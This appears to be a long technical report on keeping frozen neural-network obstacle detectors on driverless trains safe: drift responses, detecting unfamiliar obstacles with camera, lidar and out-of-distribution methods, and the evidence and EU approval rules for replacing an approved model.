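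The operator could also run a newer model on the same train in shadow mode, where it sees the same images but has no connection to the brakes. safe.trAIn lists shadow running among the ways to test a detector under real conditions, and it is just as useful after approval. People review every case where the two models disagree. If that happens once every ten hours, a fleet that runs 500,000 hours a year produces 50,000 cases, which take about 140 hours to review at ten seconds each. Because the shadow model can't affect the train, its developer can update it as often as they like, even if the approved model never changes. Shadow running also puts the operator in an awkward position, since every confirmed miss by the approved model is evidence that a better model is already on board and not in use.

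### What to do when the alarm comes

In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom consider it feasible to detect that data have left the stated limits. They see the difficulty in responding, because if the operator retrains the model, it also has to revise the operational design domain, which they describe as costly and slow. A model that is never updated can't be retrained, so the operator has to change something else.

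The cheapest response is to undo the change by cleaning the lens, refitting the original type of glass or cutting back the bushes. This keeps the images close to the training data without changing the model, and it works for many of the slow changes. It becomes harder when the camera manufacturer no longer exists, and it isn't possible for changes such as new car designs replacing those of the 2020s.

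If that fails, the train can go more slowly. With a deceleration of 1 m/s² and one second to react, the highest speed at which it can still stop in time depends on the distance at which detection is reliable:

| Reliable detection distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 650 m | 126 km/h |
| 450 m | 104 km/h |
| 300 m | 85 km/h |
| 150 m | 59 km/h |
| 50 m | 33 km/h |

Closer obstacles are also easier to recognise. In Guo and Rambach's tests, the score fell from about 70 within 15 metres to about 40 at 75 metres. But the operator can only choose a row of the table if it knows the new detection distance, which a monitor of brightness and colour doesn't provide. If the network fails to recognise an object at any distance, a lower speed limit does little beyond making the collision less violent.

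A human can take over instead. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey of mobile robots, names a fail-safe mode and a handover to a human operator as the two responses to unfamiliar input. Remote driving is plausible for a single train with a fault, but drift affects the whole fleet at once because all the trains carry the same model. If 100 trains each run 5,000 hours a year, an average of 57 are moving at any time, and each would need its own remote driver. The remote driver also sees through the train's camera, so if a clouded windscreen caused the alarm, the driver's view is clouded too.

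The last resort is to withdraw the detector, completely or only in the conditions where it has become unreliable. In the day and night example, an operator that stopped driverless running after dark would bring the miss probability back to 1%. In December it would lose about half of a timetable that runs from 6:00 to 22:00 unless it had drivers to cover those hours, and after 15 years of driverless running it may not have any.

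Each of these responses costs the operator money or reduces service, and the alarms are often ambiguous because many shifts turn out to be harmless. The operator is therefore continually tempted to raise the limit instead. EPSF already expects the scope of use to cover degraded modes, including limits on speed, light and weather and any duties passed on to the operator. The drift monitor's limits and the response to each alarm belong in the same document, so that the operator can't loosen them later without asking the authority.

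## What does a frozen detector do with an obstacle it has never seen?

A detector trained on a fixed list of classes tends to ignore an object that isn't on the list or label it as one of the listed classes. The wrong label usually does no harm, since a train should brake for a parcel and a rock alike, but ignoring the object is a miss. A frozen model can't learn the object later, so before approval the developer has to choose a method that also reacts to unlisted objects. Railway researchers have tried several such methods, but many of their tests used obstacles pasted into pictures, and none has shown a miss probability as low as the 1% that safe.trAIn proposed.

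### What turns up on the track

People and road vehicles dominate the accident statistics, followed by fallen trees, rocks and animals, then an open-ended list that includes bicycles, shopping trolleys, cable drums, luggage and whatever people throw off bridges. The obstacles also vary by country. In December 2025, an express train killed seven elephants in the Indian state of Assam (Kumar, Peelam and colleagues, 2026, *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision*). India has an optical-fibre warning system, but cost and false alarms have limited it to 20 of the country's 101 elephant corridors. The training data for a network trained on European images probably included no elephants on railway tracks.

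Accident statistics are a poor guide for a developer because they record harm, so a collision in which the train pushes an object aside may go unrecorded. On a driverless train, nobody is at the front to hear the impact. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) states that fully automated railways that aren't closed off absolutely need sensors to register such collisions, and describes earlier designs with an acceleration sensor on the front of the train. Its literature review found no dataset of rail vehicle collisions.

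Public image collections contain few rare obstacles. RailSem19, the most widely used, has 8,500 pictures taken from the front of trains and trams, nearly all showing normal running. Guo and Rambach found no public dataset made for railway obstacles when they built their synthetic one in 2025. In 2026, Bätz and colleagues published the first set of railway perception challenges. The five challenges cover rails, objects, vegetation, tracking moving objects and estimating the train's own motion, but none covers objects outside a given list.

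### How many of the next obstacles will be new?

A railway can estimate this from its own records, using a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose the railway has recorded 1,000 obstacles and sorted them by type, and 30 of them are the only one of their type: one sofa, one hay bale, one canoe and so on. If $N$ is the number of records and $N_1$ the number of one-offs, the chance that the next obstacle belongs to a type missing from the records is about

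$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{30}{1000} = 3\%$$

A record picked at random has a type not found among the other 999 only if it is one of the 30 one-offs, which happens 3% of the time. The next obstacle on the line is related to the 1,000 records in nearly the same way as that record is to the other 999, so the chance that its type is new is also about 3%.

For a frozen model, this share doesn't shrink over time. If the first canoe after approval appears in year two, the railway can add it to its records, but the model will be just as unprepared for a canoe in year 30. A fleet of 100 trains that meets 650 obstacles a year would meet about 20 a year that are of types absent from the training data, or nearly 700 over 35 years.

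A 3% share already breaks the 1% target if the detector misses all of these objects. Suppose it misses 0.5% of the familiar types. To stay within 1% overall, it can then miss at most

$$\frac{0.01 - 0.97 \times 0.005}{0.03} \approx 17\%$$

of the unfamiliar ones. For a hazard rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, with one obstacle every 770 hours, it could miss only about one unfamiliar object in 390, even if it never missed a familiar one.

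The rule assumes that future obstacles come from the same mixture as past ones, so it leaves out whatever people invent after approval. Sampling error is large with only 30 one-offs, so another 1,000 records from the same line could plausibly give 2% or 4%. The estimate also depends on how finely the railway sorts its records. If the clerk writes "object" for the sofa, the hay bale and the canoe, there are no one-offs and the estimate falls to zero, which gives the developer no information about the network. The records also take time to collect. The European region whose accidents Lahneche and colleagues studied took two years to record 921 events.

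### Why a network ignores what it has no class for

An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class from its list and a score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that training teaches the detector to locate objects of the listed classes and to ignore all other objects along with the background. Suppose the list has only people, vehicles and animals, and a training picture contains a shopping trolley. The annotators draw no box around the trolley, so each time the network proposes one, the training algorithm counts it as an error and adjusts the weights to suppress it. The network may therefore have learned to ignore trolleys.

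The threshold makes this worse. If the trolley on the line scores 0.05 as a person, 0.21 as a vehicle and 0.05 as an animal, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports nothing, whereas a threshold of 0.2 would make it report a vehicle and the train would stop. But developers usually choose the threshold that scores best on a test set of known classes, without considering objects like trolleys.

*RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a railway picture in which a detector misses a bicycle on the rail and logs "No objects". The team trained the detector on RailSem19, with added labels for people, vehicles and other common obstacles.

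*Beyond Known Objects* (2026), a study of road scenes, also notes that standard detectors have no explicit mechanism for unknown objects. Developers can try to add one by giving the network an extra class for everything else. Guo and Rambach did this by pasting random polygons with random textures onto pictures of track and labelling them "unseen obstacles". On their 80-metre test site, they then placed real objects that had had no class of their own in training. The table gives the range of the four detectors' scores, out of 100.

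| Real object | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| Steel board | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| White cube | 59.4 | 64.7 |
| Green cube | 57.4 | 63.3 |
| Branch | 43.7 | 48.4 |

The same detectors scored between 56 and 67 on the whole test set, so they handled compact unfamiliar objects about as well as familiar ones. They labelled some of the cubes and parcels as rocks, but that mistake wouldn't matter for a train. They did much worse on branches, which Guo and Rambach attribute to the branches' complex shapes and textures. This is a serious gap because fallen trees are among the most common obstacles on a railway. All of these tests were also at short range, and at 70 metres the objects were less than 20 pixels across.

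### Learning what clear track looks like

The alternative is to learn the track instead of the obstacles. Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) trained a network without any images of obstacles on a railway in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*.

The training set combined 26,810 pieces cut from RailSem19 pictures of empty track with about 1.28 million ordinary photographs of other things. The network learned to classify each pixel as railway or not railway. In service, a map and the train's position would show which pixels should be track. Any of those pixels that the network classifies as "not railway" is an anomaly, and a dense patch of anomalies counts as an obstacle, whatever the object is.

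The researchers deliberately limited the network to a small window around each pixel, 21 pixels across. A standard network that takes in much more of the picture learned that whatever lies between two rails is railway, since that was true of every training picture, and it confidently classified small or brownish objects as track. With the small window, the network has to classify by the texture itself.

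The method was tested on 7,142 railway pictures with objects pasted onto them. An obstacle counted as found if the centre of the anomalous patch fell inside the object's box. The small-window network had an F1 score of 0.863, against 0.535 for the standard network. F1 combines misses and false alarms. If the two were equally common, 0.863 would mean the network found about 86% of the objects. Windows of 13 and 51 pixels did slightly worse, at 0.836 and 0.832.

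An 86% detection rate on single pictures is well below 99%, though a train would have many pictures of each obstacle. The test doesn't give results by distance or count false alarms per kilometre of clear track, and both would matter to an assessor. A wire trolley would probably be hard to detect, since most of each small window would still show ballast. The method also depends on the map. If the train's estimated heading is wrong by half a degree, the expected track is 1.7 m off to the side at 200 m, and the network will correctly classify the grass there as not railway, causing a false alarm.

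The simpler of the two designs that Brucker and colleagues tried has known failures on unusual track. It marked sand between the rails, which the training pictures lacked, as an obstacle. In the second design, one network redraws the scene without any obstacle and another compares the two pictures. The best versions handled grass and sand better, but the design failed when an object hid so much of the track that the first network couldn't redraw it. The researchers think the simpler design may be preferable in a safety-critical system because it has fewer ways to fail.

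### Checking the space with lidar

Lidar allows a similar check using geometry. The software places the train's outline, with a safety margin, at each point along the track ahead, which gives a tunnel-shaped volume called the clearance gauge. The software then discards every laser reflection from outside that volume and treats anything left as an obstacle.

*The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (2021) describes a backup to an object detector that checks for anything inside the tram's clearance gauge. Choosing the gauge was a compromise, because a low floor catches objects near the ground but also tall weeds. Raising the floor to 30 cm to ignore the weeds could also make the check miss a person lying between the rails.

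Hand-written rules can also have blind spots. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) reports tests of train software called KalTrain with virtual objects of increasing size. The software reliably grouped the laser points into objects up to an edge length of almost 2 m, but at its default settings it no longer recognised larger ones as objects. A tester who assumed that bigger obstacles are always easier to find would have stopped testing too early. In another run, the software stopped the train for an object close to the clearance gauge but outside it.

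The most recent test was of TunnelGuard, a lidar system for metros built by developers on the Russian island of Sakhalin. It took third place in a Moscow competition, according to Взгляд's *Сахалинские ИТ-специалисты разработали систему зрения для беспилотного метро* (2026). The developers wrote a mathematical model of a normal tunnel, with its walls, vault, rails and train outline, and of the lidar's behaviour. The system treats anything that deviates from the model as a possible obstacle, and a learned component decides the doubtful cases. The Russian magazine Профиль reports that the system detected a real person on the track at 55.5 m in 58 of 60 frames and reduced false emergency stops on sections of a new line from 10.3 to 1.8 per kilometre. It processes each frame in 56 to 70 milliseconds on a laptop processor, within the limit of 100.

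If the 60 frames were independent, two misses would show only that the system misses fewer than about 10% of frames. But 60 frames last only six seconds at ten frames a second, so they may all show one person standing in one place. That would be one successful detection in one encounter, which rules out only a miss probability above 95%. The result is still good for that one person, because missing two frames in six seconds hardly delays the brakes. It doesn't show how the system would handle somebody lying down, in dark clothes that reflect little laser light, or around a curve.

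The false stops are a bigger problem. At the improved rate, a train averaging 40 km/h would make 72 false stops an hour. That is 720,000 times the KOMPAS project's limit, cited by Tagiew, of one in 10,000 hours. Requiring an object to persist over many frames would remove some false stops, but probably not those caused by a bracket or drainage channel that the model fails to include, because such objects appear in every frame.

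Distance also limits a lidar check. A train that can brake at 1 m/s² and reacts within a second has to stay below about 34 km/h to stop within 55.5 m. Farther away, the laser beams spread out. With beams 0.1 degrees apart in both directions, a standing person 1.7 m tall and 0.4 m wide returns about 70 points at 55.5 m and about five at 200 m. An object that returns five points is hard to tell from dust or steam. On a fast main line, a lidar check can therefore catch some of the camera's misses, though late, but it can't replace the camera.

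### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

An out-of-distribution score rises as an input becomes less like the known data. Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024) developed one in *Finding Dino*, with funding from safe.trAIn, and tested it on railway images.

They start from a large network that had already learned general visual features from 142 million images, and they leave its weights alone. An expert lists the classes that belong in the scene. For the railway these were train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole. Between 5 and 20 examples of each class are enough to build a set of typical feature values. For every pixel of a new picture, the software computes the similarity $v$ to the closest known example and turns it into a score for unfamiliarity:

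$$w = 1 - \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

A pixel with $w$ above 0.55 counts as unknown.

Used alone, the score did very badly on railway pictures, with an overlap score of only 8% for the unknown objects. The researchers explain that vegetation and buildings weren't on the list, so the software flagged them too. The formula probably contributes as well. If $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the extremes within one picture, as the formula suggests, the least familiar pixel always gets a score of 1, even on a clear track. For example, if the similarities in such a picture run from 0.7 to 0.9, every pixel below 0.79 counts as unknown.

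Adding a second pretrained network that outlines whatever stands out as an object greatly improved the method, raising the overlap to 83%. The software now marks an outline as unknown only if most of the pixels inside it are unknown. This removes distant bushes, which the second network treats as background, but it might also remove a fallen tree for the same reason.

The method also does not flag a pole lying across the rails or a person on the track, because "pole" and "person" are known classes. It would have to work alongside an ordinary detector for people and a separate check for familiar objects in the wrong place.

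Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should aim to catch the network's wrong answers, whether or not the input is unusual. If the network correctly reports an unfamiliar trolley, no alarm is needed. The network may also miss a dark trunk that gets a low score for unfamiliarity because similar trunks were common in training. Their experiments on standard datasets showed that judging monitors by how well they spot unusual inputs can be misleading. An assessor therefore needs to know what share of the detector's misses the monitor catches and how many false stops it adds.

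### Describing the obstacle in words

Some large pretrained models can look for objects from a written description. They have learned from huge numbers of pictures with text, and they convert picture regions and phrases into lists of numbers that they can compare. An engineer supplies phrases such as "shopping trolley" or "fallen branch", and the model reports regions that match one of them closely enough. The phrases can describe objects for which the developer has no railway pictures.

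In the bicycle example from Zhang and colleagues, a multimodal model, which takes pictures and text together, reported the bicycle that the ordinary detector had missed. But its instructions had named bicycles as something to look for, so this one picture is little evidence of how the model would handle objects that nobody thought to name. An engineer can use a general phrase such as "any object on the rails", but the model then has to distinguish objects from the track itself, which is the same problem as in the clear-track methods.

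Their benchmark doesn't answer the question either, because it measures the quality of answers about images, not how often a model finds an obstacle at 300 m. It contains 20,000 questions about single pictures and 1,168 about video clips, and another AI model scores the answers. A third model wrote the questions and reference answers. The researchers audited 1,000 of those about single pictures, and more than 95% passed. Up to one in 20 reference answers may therefore be wrong, which is too many for the test to establish a miss probability of 1%.

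Multimodal models improve quickly, and a current one would probably recognise most things that a person would. Zhang and colleagues still see two problems with using them on trains. One is the computing time for continuous video, and the other is hallucination, where a model describes something that isn't in the picture. Hallucination could make the train stop for nothing or make the model miss a real obstacle.

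The operator could add "delivery robot" to the list of phrases in 2040 without changing the weights, which is attractive for a model that is never updated. The change would probably still need a new approval, because the list, like the weights, determines how the system responds, so CENELEC's rules for application software would apply to it. The new phrase could also cause false alarms on objects that the detector used to ignore correctly.

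### Staged, pasted and generated obstacles

Unusual obstacles such as canoes appear on tracks too rarely for developers to wait for enough real examples, so they make their own. They can put real objects on a test track, paste cut-out objects into pictures, generate images of them, or place them in a simulator. Guo and Rambach took 10,000 frames of empty track from internet videos and added objects from public photographs and from an image generator, using prompts that specified the type and number of objects, the weather and the distance.

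The detector's score on real test pictures depended on how the researchers blended in the pasted objects. It scored 58.3 with no processing, 62.1 when they matched each object's colour and light to its surroundings, and 63.7 when they also scaled the object and used random textures. The random textures alone added only 0.4 points. The researchers acknowledge that differences remain in shadows, lighting and scale.

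Guo and Rambach tested on real objects, while the other two camera experiments tested on artificial ones. Brucker and colleagues smoothed the edges of their pasted objects and added blur and noise, but a network that examines windows of 21 pixels might still react to traces of the pasting, which a real trolley would not have. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used software to replace something already in the picture with a new object, which worked poorly where there was nothing plausible to replace. Their test may therefore contain few objects on bare track, where an obstacle matters most.

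safe.trAIn couldn't show that it had this gap under control. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the project had a theoretical argument for handling the gap, but they knew of no publication that demonstrated its absence. The project was also unable to show that its detector was reliable in corner cases, meaning rare and difficult situations within the operational design domain. For that, they write, developers need a method for finding the corner cases, enough evidence that the model copes with them, and a dependable way to recognise in service anything that training didn't cover. None of the experiments above provides the last of these.

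Measuring the gap between a detector's performance on synthetic and real obstacles requires real ones. Even if a detector finds all 10,000 synthetic obstacles in a test, the developer still needs to test it on 299 real ones without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses less than 1% of real obstacles. Synthetic obstacles are useful earlier, for finding weaknesses to repair before the weights are frozen.

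Objects that appear only once in the railway's own records could make a better test of how the detector handles unfamiliar obstacles. The developer keeps the sofa, the hay bale and the canoe out of the training data, then puts real ones on a track. If the detector finds 17 such objects of different types without a miss, that supports a claim that it misses fewer than about 17% of unfamiliar objects, the limit calculated above for an unfamiliar share of 3%. Withholding these types raises that share somewhat, so the test would have to be larger, perhaps twice as large, but it would still take only a few days at a test centre.

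### When the track changes instead

A method that models the clear track needs no update when a new kind of object appears. A delivery robot designed after the model was trained is still a deviation from ballast, sleepers and rails. This suits a model that is never updated, because the track changes more slowly than the things that end up on it. Bätz and colleagues found that training on RailSem19, a dataset from 2019, worked about as well for finding rails as training on newer images.

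Such a model may need an update when the track itself changes. If an infrastructure manager replaces ballast with concrete slab, lets grass grow between tram rails or fixes new cable brackets to a tunnel wall, the model may report the railway as an obstacle. These errors are mostly false alarms, which the operator would notice on the first morning, whereas a fixed-class detector can miss delivery robots without the operator noticing. Engineers plan most track works in advance, so the operator can run the frozen model over the rebuilt section before reopening it.

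Some systems avoid the problem by continually updating their model of what is normal. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* describes fixed lidars that compare each scan with a background model, which is built while the crossing is empty and regularly updated afterwards. Doing this on a train would bring back learning in service. If somebody dumps a sofa beside the rails and the system absorbs it into the background, the system may still treat the sofa as normal after a storm pushes it onto the line. An operator with a frozen model would have to make each such change deliberately, by surveying the empty track again and testing the result. If the model describes a tunnel by its measurements, engineers can check the new survey against the wall, but a network that learned what ballast looks like from 26,810 pictures would have to be retrained, which means a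 new release.

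## What does it take to replace an approved model?

Suppose a fleet of 100 driverless trains enters service in 2030 with a frozen detector. In 2038, two of them hit delivery robots stuck on level crossings after the detector logged a clear track. If one obstacle in 500 is now a robot and the fleet meets 650 obstacles a year, the detector will miss about 1.3 robots a year, or about 35 by the time the trains retire in 2065. A developer could retrain the network in days, but getting the new release onto the trains would take much longer. The operator has to satisfy a software standard and two EU regulations, and show how much of the 2030 evidence still applies.

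### Before anyone retrains

Clause 9.2 of EN 50716 covers software maintenance and applies to every change, even a minor one. It requires an analysis of how each reported problem affects safety, and precautions in proportion to the risk while engineers look for a correction. For a fault in obstacle detection, the operator might slow its trains at level crossings.

The supplier has to decide whether the change is major or minor before starting work, and from SIL 1 upwards the assessor evaluates that decision. Older software has to meet the whole standard only after a major change.

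CENELEC also requires at least the same expertise, tools and documentation for maintenance as for the original development. For a neural network, this means keeping the training images, the labelling rules and a working copy of the training program, possibly for decades. The supplier can use a newer version of the training program. Evidence for the old version can count towards the new one if the supplier can credibly identify what changed and show that significant new faults are unlikely. Evidence for a network's old weights can't count towards new weights in this way, because nobody can do the same analysis for weights.

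### What does the change touch?

An impact analysis identifies which parts of the software, and which other systems, a change will affect. Table A.10 of EN 50716 lists this analysis as highly recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. The analysis ends with a decision to verify again only the changed components, all the affected components, or the complete system. Under clause 6.6, it must also cover which validation and assessment the supplier will repeat and the combined effect of several changes, since small changes can together require a full retest.

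Tracing the effects of a change works well for conventional software. If an engineer changes how long two detection channels may contradict each other before the voter signals a fault, they can find every function that uses that number by searching the code.

Retraining can change every weight in the network. Even if the developer retrains only the last layer, any output could change, because every output passes through that layer.

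The toy detector shows what a useful analysis would look like. Its score for blocked width $w$ and contrast $c$ is $\alpha \max(0, w-0.2) + \beta \max(0, c-0.5)$, and its threshold is 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, it misses a narrow pale post ($w = 0.25$, $c = 0.9$), which scores 0.05. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the post's score to 0.25. An engineer can work out that this change affects only inputs with $c$ above 0.5, so every earlier test with lower contrast remains valid. The change can only raise scores, so the detector can't lose an obstacle it used to find. But it can cause new false alarms, for example for a white paint mark ($w = 0.05$, $c = 0.9$), which now scores 0.2. Nobody can work out the effects of a change this way for a network with millions of weights, so the complete detector has to be verified again.

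To detect a new kind of obstacle, such as delivery robots, the developer can leave the approved network unchanged and add a small second network that detects only that obstacle. The train brakes if either network detects something. The existing evidence about how often the approved network misses obstacles then still applies in full, provided that the second network can't slow down or crash the first. However, this causes more false alarms, and after ten such additions the train would carry eleven networks.

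### The safe.trAIn loop

MLOps organises machine learning as a continuous loop of development, release and monitoring. The safe.trAIn project designed a version for trains that includes the safety evidence. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* gives three reasons to expect repeated retraining: problems found in service, a changing environment, and new laws. A new law might, for example, require additional test cases, so even a model that has not deteriorated may need replacing.

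For the robot release, the team starts the loop by collecting pictures of robots, generating synthetic ones and checking the labels for inconsistencies. Software can calculate many measures of data quality, but people have to interpret some of them. For example, one tool produces three-dimensional histograms that an expert has to read.

The team then trains the network and tests it in isolation. The pipeline can produce training curves, robustness tests and performance figures automatically. If the network fails a requirement, the team can return to any earlier stage, including the data.

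Next, engineers combine the network with the conventional software and test both in simulation. They repeat the tests with the real computer and sensors, partly to check that the network produces its output fast enough. Field tests start in shadow mode, and the new release controls the brakes only in later test runs.

Each result becomes evidence in the safety case. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the threshold a result must reach is difficult to choose because it is often unclear how, say, a slightly lower robustness score affects the safety of the train. They recommend that a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists choose the threshold. People are also needed for reviews, although software can generate part of the documentation.

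An independent assessor then examines the safety case, and if it passes, the release enters service. Monitoring is supposed to detect unfamiliar situations and collect data on them, and these data start the next round.

The project automated much of the work of producing evidence, but people still have to judge it. The 2023 paper lists two open problems at the assessment stage: how to deliver the documents at the end of every round, and how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system. It also leaves open how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data change. Zeller and Schnitzer's account of the results, published two years later, doesn't solve these problems, and neither paper describes taking a second release through an assessment. Reassessment takes so long that updates to conventional railway software are months or years apart, and a faster pipeline doesn't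 shorten it.

### How much of the old evidence carries over?

The simplest option is for the supplier to repeat the test for the 1% target with 299 fresh obstacles, but that test is too coarse to show whether a new release is better than the old one. The robots account for only 0.2% of obstacles, so a release that finds every robot but newly misses 0.3% of the other obstacles is worse than the old one. It would still have a 41% chance of passing.

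A comparison on recorded obstacles is much sharper. If the trains have stored their images of every obstacle since 2030, the developer has about 5,200 encounters to replay. A new release can miss an obstacle only if the old one also missed it or if the new one lost it, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + p_{\text{lost}}$$

where $p_{\text{lost}}$ is the share of obstacles that the old release found and the new one misses. Suppose the old release missed only robots. Its miss probability for everything else is then below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. If the new release finds all 5,200 on replay, $p_{\text{lost}}$ is also below about 0.06%. Together, the two limits support a miss probability below 0.12% for familiar obstacles, with at least 90% confidence. For the robots, the developer needs new evidence. Finding 59 staged robots without a miss takes about 30 hours and supports a miss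 probability below 5% for robots, which adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average.

Replay has three weaknesses. The old release braked when it detected each obstacle, so the rest of the recording shows a slowing train. If the new release would have reacted later, it would have received images from a faster train, and the replay is no longer valid. The limit on $p_{\text{old}}$ also assumes that somebody noticed every miss. Finally, if the developer also wants to train on these recordings, it can't use the same ones for the comparison, and keeping half for each purpose doubles the limit on $p_{\text{lost}}$ to 0.12%.

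An assessor can also take into account the supplier's record with earlier releases. Suppose the assessor believes that the new release either matches the old one, which misses 0.05% of obstacles, or misses 1%, and wants to be 95% sure that it matches. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, gives a probability of $(k+1)/(k+2)$ that the next release is good after $k$ good releases in a row.

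| Good releases so far | Chance that the next is good | Fresh obstacles needed, without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 309 |
| 8 | 90% | 79 |
| 17 | 95% | 6 |

The first replacement gets no reduction in the evidence required. An operator who plans never to update a model but then has to, perhaps because the manufacturer has stopped making the computer it runs on, therefore needs the most evidence. The last row should make any assessor uneasy, because six obstacles provide almost no evidence on their own and the result depends on assuming that the eighteenth release resembles the earlier ones. That assumption is false if the eighteenth release comes with a new camera.

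### Putting the release on the trains

CENELEC requires a way to return to the previous release whenever an operator installs a new one. The software must identify its own version, so that the operator can confirm what each train has loaded. If trains with different releases operate at the same time, the operator must ensure that this causes no harm.

These rules allow a gradual introduction, in which a few trains get the new release first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini gave this practice a mathematical basis for self-driving cars. They showed how safe operation on a small scale can justify confidence in the next, larger stage. A simplified version of the argument assumes that the assessor is 90% sure that the release never misses and makes no assumption about how bad it is otherwise. If $q$ is the miss probability of a bad release, and the trains have met $t$ obstacles without a miss, the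 chance of at least one miss in the next $n$ is at most

$$\max_q \frac{0.1\,(1-q)^t\left(1-(1-q)^n\right)}{0.9+0.1\,(1-q)^t}$$

With no earlier running, this chance of a miss is 10%. If the next stage is as long as all the earlier running ($n = t$), it falls to 2.6%, because a very bad release would already have missed something and a slightly bad one probably won't miss anything in the next stage either. These figures leave out the rare misses of a good release, which no real network avoids entirely.

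The operator could run the new release on five trains for a year, which would meet about 32 obstacles, then on 10, 20, 40 and 80 trains for six months each. Each stage after the first would add as much running as all the earlier stages combined, and the whole fleet would have the release after three years. In the meantime, the trains still waiting for it would miss about three more robots.

### Does the railway authority have to approve it again?

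Two separate tests apply in the EU. The first, set by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, is whether the change is "significant". Under the August 2015 consolidated version, a change with no impact on safety needs no formal risk process. For any other change, the proposer, who may be the operator or the manufacturer, uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether it is significant, unless a national rule settles the matter.

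| Criterion | The robot release |
|---|---|
| Worst credible consequence of a failure | A fatal collision |
| Novelty for the railway and the organisation | High for the first replacement, lower for the fifth |
| Complexity | One changed file, whose effects nobody can trace |
| Inability to monitor the change and step in | A problem, because many misses leave no trace |
| Inability to go back | No problem, because the trains can reload the old release |
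| Other recent changes that were not significant on their own | Depends on the history of the detector |

The Commission doesn't weight the criteria. Reversibility is the best argument for treating a new release as not significant, but the possible consequences make that hard to defend for a detector that replaces the driver. If the change is not significant, the proposer only has to document why. If it is significant, the proposer carries out the full risk process, an independent body assesses it, and the proposer declares in writing that all identified risks are under control.

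The old release could serve as the reference system. It is a much closer match than a human driver because it uses the same sensors and interfaces and runs on the same lines. But the European Commission requires that a reference system would still qualify for approval, and the operator is replacing this one because it misses robots. The regulation does not require a reference system to cover every hazard, so the proposer could use the old release as the benchmark for people, cars and trees, and estimate the risk from robots explicitly.

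The second test determines whether the train itself needs a new authorisation. The June 2020 consolidation of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/545* (2018) sorts changes to an authorised vehicle type into four categories.

| Category | Type of change | New authorisation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | No deviation from the technical files | No |
| (b) | Deviates from the files and may need new checks, but leaves the basic design characteristics alone | No |
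| (c) | Alters the basic design characteristics, within the permitted limits | No, but the authority registers a new version |
| (d) | Meets the criteria for a new authorisation in the EU's rail interoperability directive | Yes |

One of the directive's criteria is whether the work may adversely affect the overall safety level of the vehicle. If "may" is read strictly, every retrained network falls in category (d), because nobody can rule out that it has become worse at detecting some obstacles. A supplier with strong replay results could argue that "overall" matters more and that the release belongs in category (b). That reading is reasonable for a well-tested release, but an operator would be unwise to rely on it without asking the authority first.

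Replacing a part during maintenance needs no authorisation if the new part has identical functions and performance, such as a new camera of the same model. A retrained network doesn't qualify, because the purpose of retraining is to change the network's performance.

The procedure also depends on who makes the change. A manufacturer that holds the type authorisation can put a release in category (b), update the technical files and keep them available. An operator that doesn't hold it must notify the authority, which has four months to object if the category is wrong or the evidence is insufficient. This second route becomes more likely over 35 years, as manufacturers close or lose interest in old trains.

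### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical AI, such as software that detects tumours in scans. Its solution is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the method.

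A plan for the train's detector might allow retraining on new kinds of obstacle if the cameras, network design and operational design domain stay the same. On recordings of at least 5,000 obstacles, the retrained model would have to run without losing a detection. It would also have to detect 59 staged examples of each new kind and stay below a limit on false alarms. The supplier would then have to introduce the release in stages. The plan would not cover a new camera or a higher speed.

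Neither EU regulation has an equivalent procedure. The closest is pre-engagement, in which an applicant asks the authority for an opinion on its approach before applying. The authority has one month to check that the file is complete and another two to respond, and the applicant then has up to 84 months to apply. The opinion can settle which rules and methods apply to that application, but it doesn't authorise later releases.

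A supplier could write the plan into the technical files and argue that a release made according to the plan doesn't deviate from those files, which would make it a category (a) change. The text doesn't exclude this reading, but it's a bold one, because category (a) requires no check by an outside body. Such a release fits more naturally in category (b), where an outside body would check that the supplier had followed the plan.

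Under EN 50716, the maintenance plan already sets out how the supplier will verify, validate and assess changes, and who approves them. But the supplier still has to classify each change before starting and analyse its impact, with the assessor involved from SIL 1 upwards. A railway could therefore agree the method and pass marks beforehand, which would avoid much of the argument over each release, but somebody independent would still have to look at every one. That is a sensible requirement for a detector that replaces the driver, at least until a few releases have been approved.

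### A bad update or a stale model?

The old model misses 0.2% of obstacles because it doesn't recognise robots. The robot release is worth installing if it detects robots and misses less than 0.2% of the obstacles the old model detects. The developer can show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit by replaying recordings of about 1,500 obstacles the old model detected, provided the new model detects them all.

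Gradual ageing is harder to weigh against the risk of an update. Suppose the miss probability rises steadily over 35 years by a total of $R$. At 650 obstacles a year, this adds $650 \times 35 \times R/2$ misses. One update halfway through, if it returns the miss probability to its starting value, halves that number and avoids about $5{,}700 \times R$ misses. If the miss probability would otherwise have risen from 0.5% to 1%, the update avoids about 28 misses.

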